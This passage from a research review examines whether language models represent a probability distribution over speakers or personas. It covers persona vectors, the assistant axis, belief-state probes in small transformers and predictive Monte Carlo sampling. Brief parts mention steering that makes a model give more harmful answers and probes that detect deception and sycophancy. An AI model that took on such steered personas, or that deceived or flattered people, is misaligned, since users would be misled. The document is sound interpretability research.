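| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 | 4 | 0.98 |

The push multiplies the odds by about 7.4 in every row, but it changes the probability by 0.016 with no examples and by 0.38 with 16 or 36. The same push can therefore have little apparent effect with one prompt and a large effect with another. With the push, the model reaches even odds after 16 examples instead of 36.

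Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants to the model's average answers at some steering strengths and predicted its answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The predicted and observed numbers of examples needed to reach even odds had a correlation of 0.97. When the formula was tested on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the correlations were between 0.97 and 0.98.

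These results are good evidence that steering and examples combine additively in log-odds, but weaker evidence that the model holds a probability for the persona, because the experiment measures only answers. The formula treats the probability of a persona-matching answer as the probability of the persona, which assumes that the persona always gives that answer and the alternative never does. If the persona instead gives it 90% of the time and the alternative 20%, then a matching answer with probability 0.5 implies a probability of only 0.43 for the persona. A single character who answers at random would also give the matching answer half the time.

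The formula counts evidence differently from Bayes' rule. Under the paper's assumptions, an exact Bayesian's log-odds would grow in proportion to N, but in the formula each example adds less than the one before. This resembles tempering with a power that falls as the prompt gets longer. The formula also doesn't require interpreting steering as a change in the prior, since b and a × m are just added together. Any effect that favoured persona-matching answers by a fixed amount in every context would fit equally well, although a preference for "yes" would not, because half of the matching answers are "no".

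The held-out cases used the same personas at different steering strengths, so they don't show whether the constants for one persona would predict the results for another. The fit also holds only for moderate strengths. Stronger steering made the answers approach chance even after many examples, and steering had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini.

The formula also considers only one persona at a time, comparing it with the absence of that persona. If a prompt's answers suit both a psychopath and a narcissist, each could get a probability of 0.9, so these probabilities don't come from a single distribution over mutually exclusive candidates. Bigelow and colleagues tested a task with three possible answers, but steering still moved the model between only two hypotheses, the usual labels and a shuffled version. They acknowledge that their work is limited to binary concepts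 and leave larger sets for future work.

### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, and a way to find them automatically. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. The model writes some responses that show the trait and some that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Researchers can add the vector to steer the model, or measure how far new activations extend along it, which is called a projection.

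Projections have no natural unit. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which used them to predict a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions, found that their scale differed substantially between traits and had to rescale them using example prompts. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) projected a model's activations onto 275 role directions and seven trait directions as it read 1,652 pieces of advice written by people. It standardised each projection against the average for all the advice, so a positive score for a role means only that a text scored above that average.

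Persona vectors can also be added together to strengthen several traits at once. In *PERSONA* (2026), adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" made a model score highly on both extraversion and agreeableness. The probabilities of mutually exclusive speakers can't be combined this way, because raising the probability that a doctor is speaking lowers the total for everyone else.

A model may give a persona some probability even when no vector for it can be extracted. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method couldn't extract directions for some traits, but a vector from a related, further-trained version of the model could supply the missing direction.

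*The Assistant Axis* applies a similar method to whole characters. The researchers had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard, and averaged the activations for each character. The axis runs from the average of these characters to the model's ordinary assistant. Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to claim a human name or birthplace. The researchers also used the axis from post-trained models to steer base models. Steering towards the assistant end produced more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious purpose.

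A position on this axis measures how much the current character resembles the assistant, but many characters can share the same position. In *The Assistant Axis*, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. A middle position could come either from one character who is moderately like the assistant or from the model's uncertainty between two very different characters.

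The position also changes differently from a posterior that accumulates evidence. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous response. The researchers infer that the position depends more on the latest message than on the previous position. But each message also reflects the conversation so far, so these results don't rule out a longer memory for the speaker.

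Persona directions may still improve probes. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reduced activations to their positions along a few persona directions before training probes for deception and sycophancy. These probes worked better on new datasets than probes trained on the full activations.

### Probabilities over many candidates

To turn projections into probabilities, the experimenter has to choose a scale. Suppose the activations for the note about the fever have projections of 2 for a doctor, 1.5 for a pharmacist and 1 for a parent. Taking exponentials and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. If the experimenter doubles the projections first, the result is 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The directions alone don't determine which set is right. The experimenter can fit the scale to texts by known authors, but this fits the probabilities to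 the true speaker, who may differ from the model's estimate.

A probe with one category for each candidate can produce probabilities that add up to 1, but it needs training texts for every candidate and gives no probability to anyone else. Researchers can check whether its probabilities match a model's posterior only when they know that posterior exactly, as in the small models of the next section.

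Holmov and colleagues come closest to recovering a model's own distribution from its activations. One copy of a model reads a conversation, and a trained projection compresses its activations into 128 numbers. A second copy sees only a question about the user. The method adds the compressed information to the second copy's activations and trains the projections so that the second copy gives each possible answer the same probability as a model that has read the conversation. It covers only one attribute at a time, such as the continent where the user lives, with at most six values. Separate distributions for continent, income and gender don't give the probability of any particular combination.

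LatentQA doesn't need a fixed list. It trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, so an experimenter could ask who is speaking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that the answering model may learn superficial associations from its training examples, so fluent and accurate answers don't prove that it reads the activations faithfully. The answers would also need calibration before anyone could use them as probabilities.

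Sparse autoencoders are another way to find directions without choosing the candidates first. They are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once (*Position*, 2025). The features often correspond to recognisable concepts. Gwern's proposal *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* suggests collecting one author's texts on many subjects and keeping the features that stay active throughout. These should capture what the model has inferred about the author and leave out the subject matter.

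An experimenter could then force the model to keep those features active while it predicts someone else's writing, and measure how much worse the predictions become in bits per character. For example, a loss of 0.01 bits per character would make a text of 1,000 characters about 1,000 times less probable. Repeating this with each author's features would give a likelihood for every candidate, and Bayes' rule could combine these with a chosen prior, even for thousands of authors. This would be likelihood scoring with features in place of a written description, so small errors would still add up over a long text. Gwern reports no results, and features taken from a few samples could still include an author's favourite subjects.

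## Testing probes on models trained with known sources

Nobody knows the exact posterior for ordinary text, so researchers test probes on small models trained on sequences from artificial sources. Because the researchers set every probability in these sources, they can calculate the exact posterior at each token and check whether a probe recovers it from the activations.

### Two coins

Suppose each training sequence comes from one of two coins, chosen with equal probability. The first lands heads with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. Three heads in a row have a likelihood of 0.9³ = 0.729 under the first coin and 0.5³ = 0.125 under the second. The posterior probability of the first coin is therefore 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125), or about 0.854.

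| Tosses so far | Posterior for the first coin | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| H | 0.643 | 0.757 |
| HH | 0.764 | 0.806 |
| HHH | 0.854 | 0.841 |
| HHHT | 0.538 | 0.715 |

An experimenter could train a network to predict the tosses and then fit a probe for the posterior in the middle column. The probe would succeed even if the network stored only its next prediction, because the prediction in the last column is always 0.5 plus 0.4 times the posterior. To test whether the network stores the posterior itself, the experimenter needs a source for which different posteriors can lead to the same next prediction.

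### Sources with hidden states

A hidden Markov model is a source that produces tokens and has a set of hidden states. At each step, it produces a token and either changes state or stays in the same one. Each combination of token and next state has a fixed probability given the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. The belief state is the observer's exact posterior over the states, given the tokens so far.

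For each token x, a matrix T(x) gives the probability, in row i and column j, that a source in state i moves to state j and produces x. If b is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after token x it becomes

b′ = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

The multiplication combines the evidence in the token with the chance that the state has changed. The division rescales the result to sum to 1, as in Bayes' rule.

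One such source, Mess3, has three states and three tokens (A, B and C). In the version most of these experiments use, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then produces the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

| Tokens so far | State 1 (A) | State 2 (B) | State 3 (C) |
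|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

After A and then B, the observer still gives state 1 a probability of 0.355, because the source rarely changes state and the B could be a stray token.

### Belief states in a network's activations

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal inside the triangle. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network trained only to predict tokens would contain the same fractal.

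They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, for a million steps on batches of 64 short Mess3 sequences. The network had four layers and 64 activations per token. They then fitted a linear map from the last layer's activations to the three exact probabilities. The resulting points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A flexible enough map could produce almost any shape, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The pattern appeared gradually during training, so it didn't come from the network's design. A map fitted to 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the exact beliefs among the sequences, the fitted map sent every sequence to the centre of the triangle.

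Mess3 has the same weakness as the two coins, since its three next-token probabilities are enough to work out the belief. A second source avoids this. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and the distances between the next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for. The network had kept distinctions that didn't affect its next prediction but would affect later ones.

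For this source, no single layer contained the whole pattern. The map succeeded only when it used the activations from all the layers together, so a probe on one layer would have missed a posterior that the network had. A linear probe could also miss a posterior because accurate prediction doesn't require beliefs to be linearly readable, although training happened to make them so here. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the same source perfectly but whose beliefs are not linearly readable.

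### How closely networks follow Bayes' rule

The exact update works through the tokens in order, with each new belief depending on the last. A transformer processes them in parallel, using a mechanism called attention that lets each position draw information from earlier ones. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how one-layer transformers deal with this mismatch on several versions of Mess3. They found that attention computes roughly

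estimate for state s = p(s) + Σ_t [p(s|x_t) − p(s)]

where s is the current state and x_t is the token at position t. Each token adds its own correction to the prior, whatever the other tokens are, whereas under Bayes' rule the effect of a token depends on the rest of the sequence. Older tokens count for less because the state may have changed since. In one version of Mess3, the weight fell to 55% of its previous value with each step back.

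The activations at this stage formed a different fractal from the one for the exact beliefs, which appeared only after the next part of the layer, where each position is processed separately. A probe between the two parts would find a real intermediate estimate that differs from the posterior the network finally uses. The formula also predicted that a single attention unit would fail when the hidden state changes at most steps, because the corrections then have to alternate between positive and negative, which one unit can't do. Networks with one unit learned an incomplete pattern and predicted worse, and adding a second unit fixed the problem.

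This work adds a mechanism to explain the correlation already found between activations and beliefs. However, the formula fitted best when a state's matching token had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, while the 2024 experiment used 0.85.

Longer training doesn't necessarily bring a network closer to the exact posterior. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as in the original experiment. The probe's error fell steadily, along with the error in the networks' predictions. Farrugia-Roberts continued training one network to 100 million steps, and its probe error eventually rose and began to level off. Finite transformers can't represent the exact posterior for this source, so Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching a slightly different set of beliefs and passed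 close to the exact ones on the way. One long run is weak evidence for that explanation, but it does show that even in this simple case, the error of a probe trained on the exact posterior can come from the network rather than the probe.

### Several hidden variables at once

Ordinary text depends on several hidden variables, such as the speaker, the subject and the speaker's mood. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues combined five processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, so that every token depended on all five. A single distribution over all the combinations varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate distributions vary in only two each, or 10 in total.

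About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained network's activations, and the network kept the five distributions in nearly separate parts of its activation space. Wider networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. Separating the distributions lost nothing in this case, because the tokens gave no information about how the processes were connected.

The researchers then replaced some tokens at random, which made the exact beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. Networks still learned the 10-dimensional version within a few hundred steps, although it made their predictions worse. The networks used more dimensions only later in training, and when few tokens were replaced, they stayed close to the 10-dimensional version throughout.

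If large models do the same, they could lose information about combinations of traits. Suppose a note is equally likely to be by an impatient doctor or a patient parent. A model that stores the traits separately would assign a probability of 0.5 to the writer being a doctor and 0.5 to the writer being patient. Multiplying these gives 0.25 for a patient doctor, when the correct probability is zero. Probes for each trait could then be perfectly accurate even though the model did not represent the correct distribution over whole characters.

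### A source that stays the same

The hidden state in Mess3 can change at any token, but the choice between the two coins holds for the whole sequence, which makes it more like a speaker. Real speakers have both fixed and changing traits. For example, a doctor writing a letter remains a doctor throughout but can change mood partway through. In 2024, Shai and colleagues similarly described each user in a model's training data as a separate source with changing states.

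When the source is fixed, predictions should improve as its identity becomes clearer. With the two coins, the average uncertainty about the next toss starts at 0.88 bits and falls towards 0.73, the average for an observer who knows which coin is being tossed. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) calculated such curves for several artificial sources. The errors of their transformers converged on these curves during training.

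Such a match concerns only a network's outputs. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives an extreme example. Each of its sequences followed a new secret code that paired 20 inputs with 20 outputs, out of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes. On codes it had never seen, the network's predictions for new inputs differed from the exact Bayesian ones by less than 0.001 nats on average. But the best prediction gives equal probability to every output that hasn't appeared yet. The network could make that prediction by tracking which of the 20 outputs had appeared, without representing the probability of each code.

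Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, looked in the activations for the posterior over a fixed source. In their experiment, the source was one of 784 rectangles on a grid, and each sequence consisted of random points inside that rectangle. A linear probe gave a probability for every rectangle.

| Points seen | Accuracy, equal grid | Accuracy, unequal grid |
|---|---|---|
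| 20 | 87.3% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 88.5% |

The probe handled far more candidates than most experiments on speakers include. These accuracies are weaker evidence about whether its probabilities are right, because after 50 points the exact posterior usually favours one rectangle heavily. On the harder grid, the squared error between the probe's probabilities and the exact ones was still 0.159 after 50 points, compared with 0.008 on the easier grid. Andreas's test on invented encyclopedia authors provides similarly limited evidence about probabilities, because it measured only how often a classifier identified the author type.

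*The geometry of nonergodic composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) has the closest equivalent to a speaker with changing moods. It mixed two versions of Mess3 with different settings. Each 127-token training sequence came entirely from one version, chosen with equal probability. Both versions produce A, B and C, so no single token reveals which one is running. An ideal observer has to work out which version it is and also track its current state.

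The exact belief therefore has six entries, three for each version:

belief = (w₁ × b₁, w₂ × b₂), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Here w₁ is the posterior probability of the first version, and b₁ is the belief about that version's state if it is running. For example, if w₁ is 0.8 and b₁ is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the first three entries are 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. These sum to w₁, so a probe that recovers all six entries also provides the distribution over sources.

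A linear map from the activations recovered the six entries on new sequences with an R² of about 0.985. The same procedure on an untrained network reached 0.45, because even random connections pass on some information about recent tokens. With the untrained network as the floor, the probe scores about 97% on Garg's measure of the share recovered. The result can't come from the next-token prediction alone, because the three token probabilities vary in only two dimensions while the belief varies in five.

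This is the best evidence so far that next-token training can produce a readable posterior over sources. But the R² covers all six entries together, so it doesn't give the error in w₁ alone. Ray and colleagues report that the pattern is clearest when the network starts training with small weights. They note that a network could store the same information differently, for example by keeping w₁ apart from b₁ and b₂. A probe for the source could then succeed even if a linear map to the six combined entries failed.

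### A planted variable in natural-looking text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, brought the method closer to real language. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered its activations at every token in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea could calculate the exact posterior over the directions by comparing the probabilities that Gemma gave each token under each direction.

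A new model with 110 million parameters then learned to predict the documents. A linear probe on its activations predicted the exact posterior with an R² of 0.49 and identified the current direction for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% using the exact posterior itself. The fit is much worse than for the mixture of two Mess3 processes, perhaps because the steering influenced the text only slightly and the text varied for many other reasons. Each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, so multiplying the odds by 2.7 took 10 to 20 tokens.

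Jerpelea also trained a model on documents in which the steering could jump to any other direction, not just a neighbour. A probe on this model reached an R² of 0.41 on the original documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising how each direction affects the text, and only about 0.08 came from knowing the ring. The two models did equally well before the first change of direction in a document, where knowing the ring doesn't help. That part of the document is most like text by a single speaker, and performance there depends on how distinctively each candidate writes.

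### What changes with ordinary text

In all these experiments, the researchers knew every possible source. With ordinary text, the list of candidates may be incomplete, which can produce confident errors. Suppose a coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives 70 heads in 100 tosses. If the only candidates are coins that land heads 90% and 50% of the time, Bayes' rule favours the fair coin by about 1,260 to 1. A probe that reproduced this posterior perfectly would assign a probability close to 1 to the fair coin, even though a different coin was tossed.

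Real sources also overlap. On average, it takes about 8 tosses of the 0.9 coin to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it isn't a fair coin. For a coin that lands heads 52% of the time, it takes about 3,700. A model gains very little accuracy by telling such similar sources apart, so it may never learn to. Ray and colleagues expect the sources in real training data to range from nearly identical to completely different, and they say it is an open question how models represent that overlap.

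Size is another obstacle. Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that an exact belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a model has activations at each token. A large model would have to compress the belief state, and nobody knows which distinctions it would keep. Calculating the exact posterior would be impractical even for someone who knew the sources, so researchers train probes on large models, such as those for a user's age or gender, with substitute labels.

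Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a large model for belief states without such labels. The method groups related features in the activations and looks for groups whose values fill a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. It found all five known processes in a small model, with an average R² of 0.61, and 13 candidates in Gemma-2-9B.

Features can fill a triangle without representing probabilities if each one just covers a different region. Levinson therefore tested whether a text's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one of two tests. None of three randomly assembled groups passed either test, even though their positions also combined information from several features, which could improve prediction even if a position isn't a belief.

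The most promising candidate seemed to represent whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Pushing the activations towards one of its corners produced text of the intended kind 42% of the time, but one of the random groups reached 36%. The corner for the second person was also hard to recognise in ordinary text. Even if this shape holds probabilities, they concern a grammatical feature that many speakers share. Levinson also had no known posterior to check them against.

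## Testing sampling on models trained with known sources

Experimenters can test sampling, as well as probes, on small models trained with known sources, because they can compare the generated text with an exact posterior. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) ran such a test in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, using a method called predictive Monte Carlo. Their term "Bayes-filtered transformer" means a network trained on sequences that each come from a randomly chosen hidden source.

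The method resembles counting characters in continuations, but the experimenter calculates a number from each continuation instead of naming a speaker. The model generates a long continuation of a prompt, and the experimenter estimates the hidden quantity from the prompt and continuation together. For a coin, the estimate is the share of heads. The experimenter repeats this many times and treats the estimates as draws from the model's posterior, or from its prior if the prompt is empty. Unlike a probe for belief states, the method doesn't need access to activations or an exact posterior to train on.

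### Why long continuations can reveal a posterior

The method relies on de Finetti's theorem, a probability result from the 1930s. The theorem applies when reordering the observations never changes a sequence's probability, however long the sequence is. The probabilities are then the same as if someone had chosen a hidden source at random and that source had produced each observation independently.

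The earlier urn, which starts with one "yes" ball and one "no" ball, meets this condition. Two yeses followed by a no have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and a no followed by two yeses has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. The urn's equivalent hidden source is the speaker with a randomly chosen yes-rate.

If a model meets the condition, generating a continuation is equivalent to drawing a source from the posterior and generating the rest of the sequence from it. The share of yeses eventually settles at that source's yes-rate, so each long continuation reveals one draw. The network doesn't have to choose a source in advance, just as the host in Kocakir and Ugurdag's guessing game never chose a number.

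### A coin with an unknown bias

Aswadi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of ones and zeros. Each sequence came from a coin whose probability of producing a one was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, which is the prior Beta(1,1). A Beta(a,b) distribution has mean a/(a + b), and under Bayes' rule, observing a one adds 1 to a and observing a zero adds 1 to b.

Their prompt contained 5 ones and 27 zeros, so the exact posterior is Beta(6,28), with mean 0.176 and standard deviation 0.064. They generated 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses and calculated the share of ones in each completed sequence. The histogram of these shares closely followed Beta(6,28), and with an empty prompt it closely followed the uniform prior. They plotted the same comparison for nine prompts, from coins with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but gave no numerical measure of the match.

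The length of the continuations matters. The table compares two ideal models that have read this prompt, one that is still uncertain about the coin and one that treats it as known to produce ones with probability 6/34. Both give the same probability for the next toss. The figures are calculated standard deviations of the share of ones in the completed sequence.

| New tosses | Uncertain about the coin | Coin treated as known |
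|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| 32 | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| 128 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| 450 | 0.062 | 0.017 |
| No limit | 0.064 | 0 |

The two models are hard to tell apart with eight new tosses. With 450 tosses, the uncertain model's shares vary almost four times as much as the other model's, and their spread is within about 3% of the exact posterior's.

Long continuations are expensive, and this prompt alone took 450,000 next-token predictions. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, estimate the spread of the posterior without generating anything. They use how much the model's predictions changed as it read the prompt:

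posterior variance ≈ (1/n²) Σ_k k² (g_k − g_(k−1))²

Here n is the number of tosses in the prompt, and g_k is the predicted probability of a one after k tosses. Predictions that still change a lot late in the prompt indicate the model remains uncertain about the coin. On a sequence of 200 tosses, this estimate closely matched the exact posterior. The estimate is an approximation for long prompts and assumes the posterior is roughly bell-shaped.

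### Why matching average predictions is not enough

Earlier studies compared such networks' predictions with those of ideal Bayesian models. Aswadi and colleagues use a regression example to show how this comparison can mislead. The source is a pair of weights, w₁ and w₂, and each output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise. The only observation is an output of 1 for the input (1, 1), so the weights probably add up to about 1.

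A Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior leads to a posterior centred on (0.5, 0.5). A spike-and-slab prior gives extra probability to weights of exactly zero, so its posterior favours pairs near (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average of those pairs is also (0.5, 0.5).

For a new input of (1, −1), the output is w₁ − w₂ plus noise. The average prediction is 0 under both priors, but the predicted outputs cluster around 0 under the Gaussian posterior and near 1 or −1 under the other. An experimenter who compared only the averages would conclude that the two models had the same posterior.

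Comparing the full distribution of the next output would distinguish these two models, but not the two coin models in the table, which give the same probabilities for the next toss. Predictive Monte Carlo can distinguish the coin models because it measures joint predictions over long sequences.

### Urns, regression and Markov chains

Aswadi and colleagues then tested three more complicated kinds of source.

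| Source | Hidden quantity | Estimate from each sequence | New observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn with 12 kinds of ball | Share of each kind | Share of each kind drawn | 239 |
| Linear regression | Eight weights | Least-squares fit | 56 |
| Markov chain with ten states | Probability of each move between states | Number of each kind of move | 400 |

In a Markov chain, each state depends on the one before it, so order matters and de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply. A related theorem by Diaconis and Freedman applies instead. It requires that every state keep recurring, and that two sequences have the same probability whenever they start in the same state and contain the same number of each kind of move.

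Each network in this test learned from a short list of sources: eight urns, eight sets of regression weights, or four Markov chains. For all three kinds of source, samples from an empty prompt matched the list. When the prompt came from a source on the list, the samples matched the exact posterior over the list.

The match was looser for Markov chains. Aswadi and colleagues point out that each chain has 90 independent probabilities, while the network was about as small as the one for urns, which had to track only 11. The short continuations may also have contributed. In 400 steps, a chain visits each of its 10 states about 40 times on average, and the estimate adds 1 to every count to avoid dividing by zero. A move with a true probability of 0.5 would then be estimated at about 0.42.

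When the prompt came from a source that wasn't on the list, the samples for urns and Markov chains still resembled the posterior over the list, but those for regression matched neither that posterior nor the one over all possible weights. Aswadi and colleagues don't know why. The network may actually follow neither posterior, or it may violate the order condition, in which case the samples aren't draws from any posterior. A match with a known answer is therefore good evidence that both the network and the method worked, but a mismatch doesn't show which one failed.

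An ideal network would meet the order condition because its training sources do. A trained network only approximates the ideal, and Aswadi and colleagues did not check whether theirs meets the condition. The condition may be stricter than necessary. According to *TabMGP* (2025), which applies a similar method to a network for tables of data, any prediction rule leads to a posterior if its predictions converge as the sequence grows. Fortini and colleagues found that a network trained on coins was consistent with a weaker condition of this kind. They describe this as the first positive evidence for a trained model.

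However, if a model's predictions drift before they settle, the posterior from long continuations can disagree with its next prediction. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found such drift when Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised.

### The task-diversity threshold

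A network can behave like a Bayesian whose prior differs from the list of sources in its training data. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on regression problems with eight weights. They drew a list of weight sets from a Gaussian distribution and used only those sets in training. The best predictor for this training data has a prior that covers only the list.

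With up to about 64 sets on the list, the network's predictions closely matched that predictor's. With longer lists, the network also began to predict well for weights it had never seen, although this made its predictions on the training problems worse than they could have been. Further training moved the network towards the prior over the list if the list was shorter than a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 sets, and towards the full Gaussian if it was longer.

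Above the threshold, the network's effective prior therefore includes sources that never appeared in training. To test whether the network was remembering the list imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues replaced each set on the list with a small cloud of similar weights. The network still predicted new problems better than a predictor based on these clouds. The threshold depends on the network, and was between 2,048 and 4,096 sets for a smaller one.

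Aswadi and colleagues found the same shift in their sampled posteriors for all three kinds of source. For urns, the long sampled continuations revealed the shift, but the network's predictions over a prompt of 16 balls did not. The researchers explain that, early in a sequence, the network predicts more like one with a memorized list. However, the long continuations may reflect how the network predicts hundreds of tokens later, rather than what it had inferred from the 16 balls.

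If language models behave similarly, their prior over speakers could include people who wrote none of the training text, and a candidate set of training authors would omit them. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into separate tasks, so it is hard to tell whether a large model is above or below such a threshold.

### Transient generalization

The effective prior can also change during training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) follows similar regression networks as they learn. With lists of 362 or more sets, the networks approached the predictor with the Gaussian prior and stayed with it until the end of training. With lists of 16 to 128 sets, they first approached that predictor but later specialised in the list. This temporary ability to handle new sources is called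 transient generalization. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) dates its end to the point where a network's predictions become closer to the memorizing predictor's than to the general one's.

Carroll and colleagues explain the change as a trade-off between error and complexity. They borrow a result about Bayesian inference, in which the simpler solution wins as long as

n × (difference in error) < (difference in complexity) × log n

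where n is the number of training examples. The left side grows faster, so a more accurate but more complex solution eventually wins. Suppose the difference in complexity is 100. If the difference in error is 0.01, the switch comes after about 117,000 examples, and if it is 0.001, after about 1.4 million. Longer lists delay the switch because they resemble the full Gaussian more closely, which leaves less accuracy to gain from memorizing them. Measurements of error and complexity in the trained networks broadly fitted this account, although ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference.

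The formula implies that every network should eventually specialise, but those with the longest lists never did, and Carroll and colleagues do not explain why. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, suggest that the reason is limited capacity. Their networks, trained on Markov chains, generalised only temporarily when the lists were of intermediate length. They found evidence of a second, higher threshold, above which a network cannot reliably store the chains and keeps the general solution indefinitely.

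Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated when each solution to the urn task should appear. They predicted that the amount of training text needed for the general solution doesn't depend on the number of urns. They also predicted that specialisation begins when the number of training tokens exceeds roughly the number of urns times the number of kinds of ball, which is about 16,000 tokens for 512 urns with 32 kinds. Trained transformers followed both predictions. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that generalisation must eventually fade as the training text grows, unless something limits the network or its training. This is compatible with the capacity explanation.

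Aswadi and colleagues saw the same sequence in their sampled posteriors, with lists of 32 urns, 32 sets of regression weights and eight Markov chains. Two versions of a network saved at different points in the same training run can therefore have different priors, so an estimate from one version may not apply to a later one. Knowing the training data isn't enough to work out a model's prior.

### From coins to characters

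These experiments show that continuations can recover a genuine posterior, including its shape, when a model has learned from a mixture of sources and the order condition holds. This shows more than the branching test, in which the average over branches must match the original shares for any program. When the sources are known, an experimenter can check whether the variety among continuations corresponds to uncertainty about the source.

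Stories and dialogues break the order condition. An answer means something different when it comes before its question, and notes rarely begin with a sign-off like "Love, Mum". De Finetti's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the text behaves as if it came from a hidden source. The share of continuations spoken by a doctor still measures how often the model writes as a doctor, but the theorem no longer justifies treating that share as a posterior.

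Larger units of text might come closer to meeting the condition. The order of ten film reviews by one person matters much less than the order of the words within them. An experimenter could give a model a few reviews, have it generate many more by the same reviewer, and treat each review as one observation. The experimenter would still have to check whether the model's predictions depend on the order of the reviews or drift as the collection grows.

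A character also has no agreed summary statistic. The share of heads in a long sequence of tosses is the coin's bias by definition, but no such calculation identifies the speaker of a long text. One experimenter might measure formality and another might classify occupation, and they would get different distributions from the same continuations. Even a perfect posterior over formality would not give the probability that the speaker is a doctor without assumptions about how doctors write. A continuation of one or two sentences may also provide as little evidence about its speaker as eight tosses provide about a coin's bias.

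Aswadi and colleagues propose training a small transformer on a mixture of behavioural personas, then using predictive Monte Carlo to track its posterior before, during and after it reads examples of misbehaviour. Such a model could provide a known answer against which to test character counts. They report no results from this design and say it is unknown whether the method transfers to large language models.

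## Checking an estimate when the true answer is unknown

For ordinary text, nobody can calculate the exact posterior to compare with a readout, but experimenters can still check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. If they aren't, at least one of them is wrong. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

### Recombining the predictions of named speakers

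The mixture formula provides one such check. Suppose that someone asks the writer of the note about the fever, "Can you prescribe medicine?" An experimenter names each candidate speaker in turn and reads the probability that the model answers yes. In this invented example it is 0.9 for the doctor, 0.2 for the parent and 0.5 for the pharmacist. Weighting these by the posterior gives

(20/27 × 0.9) + (3/27 × 0.2) + (4/27 × 0.5) ≈ 0.763

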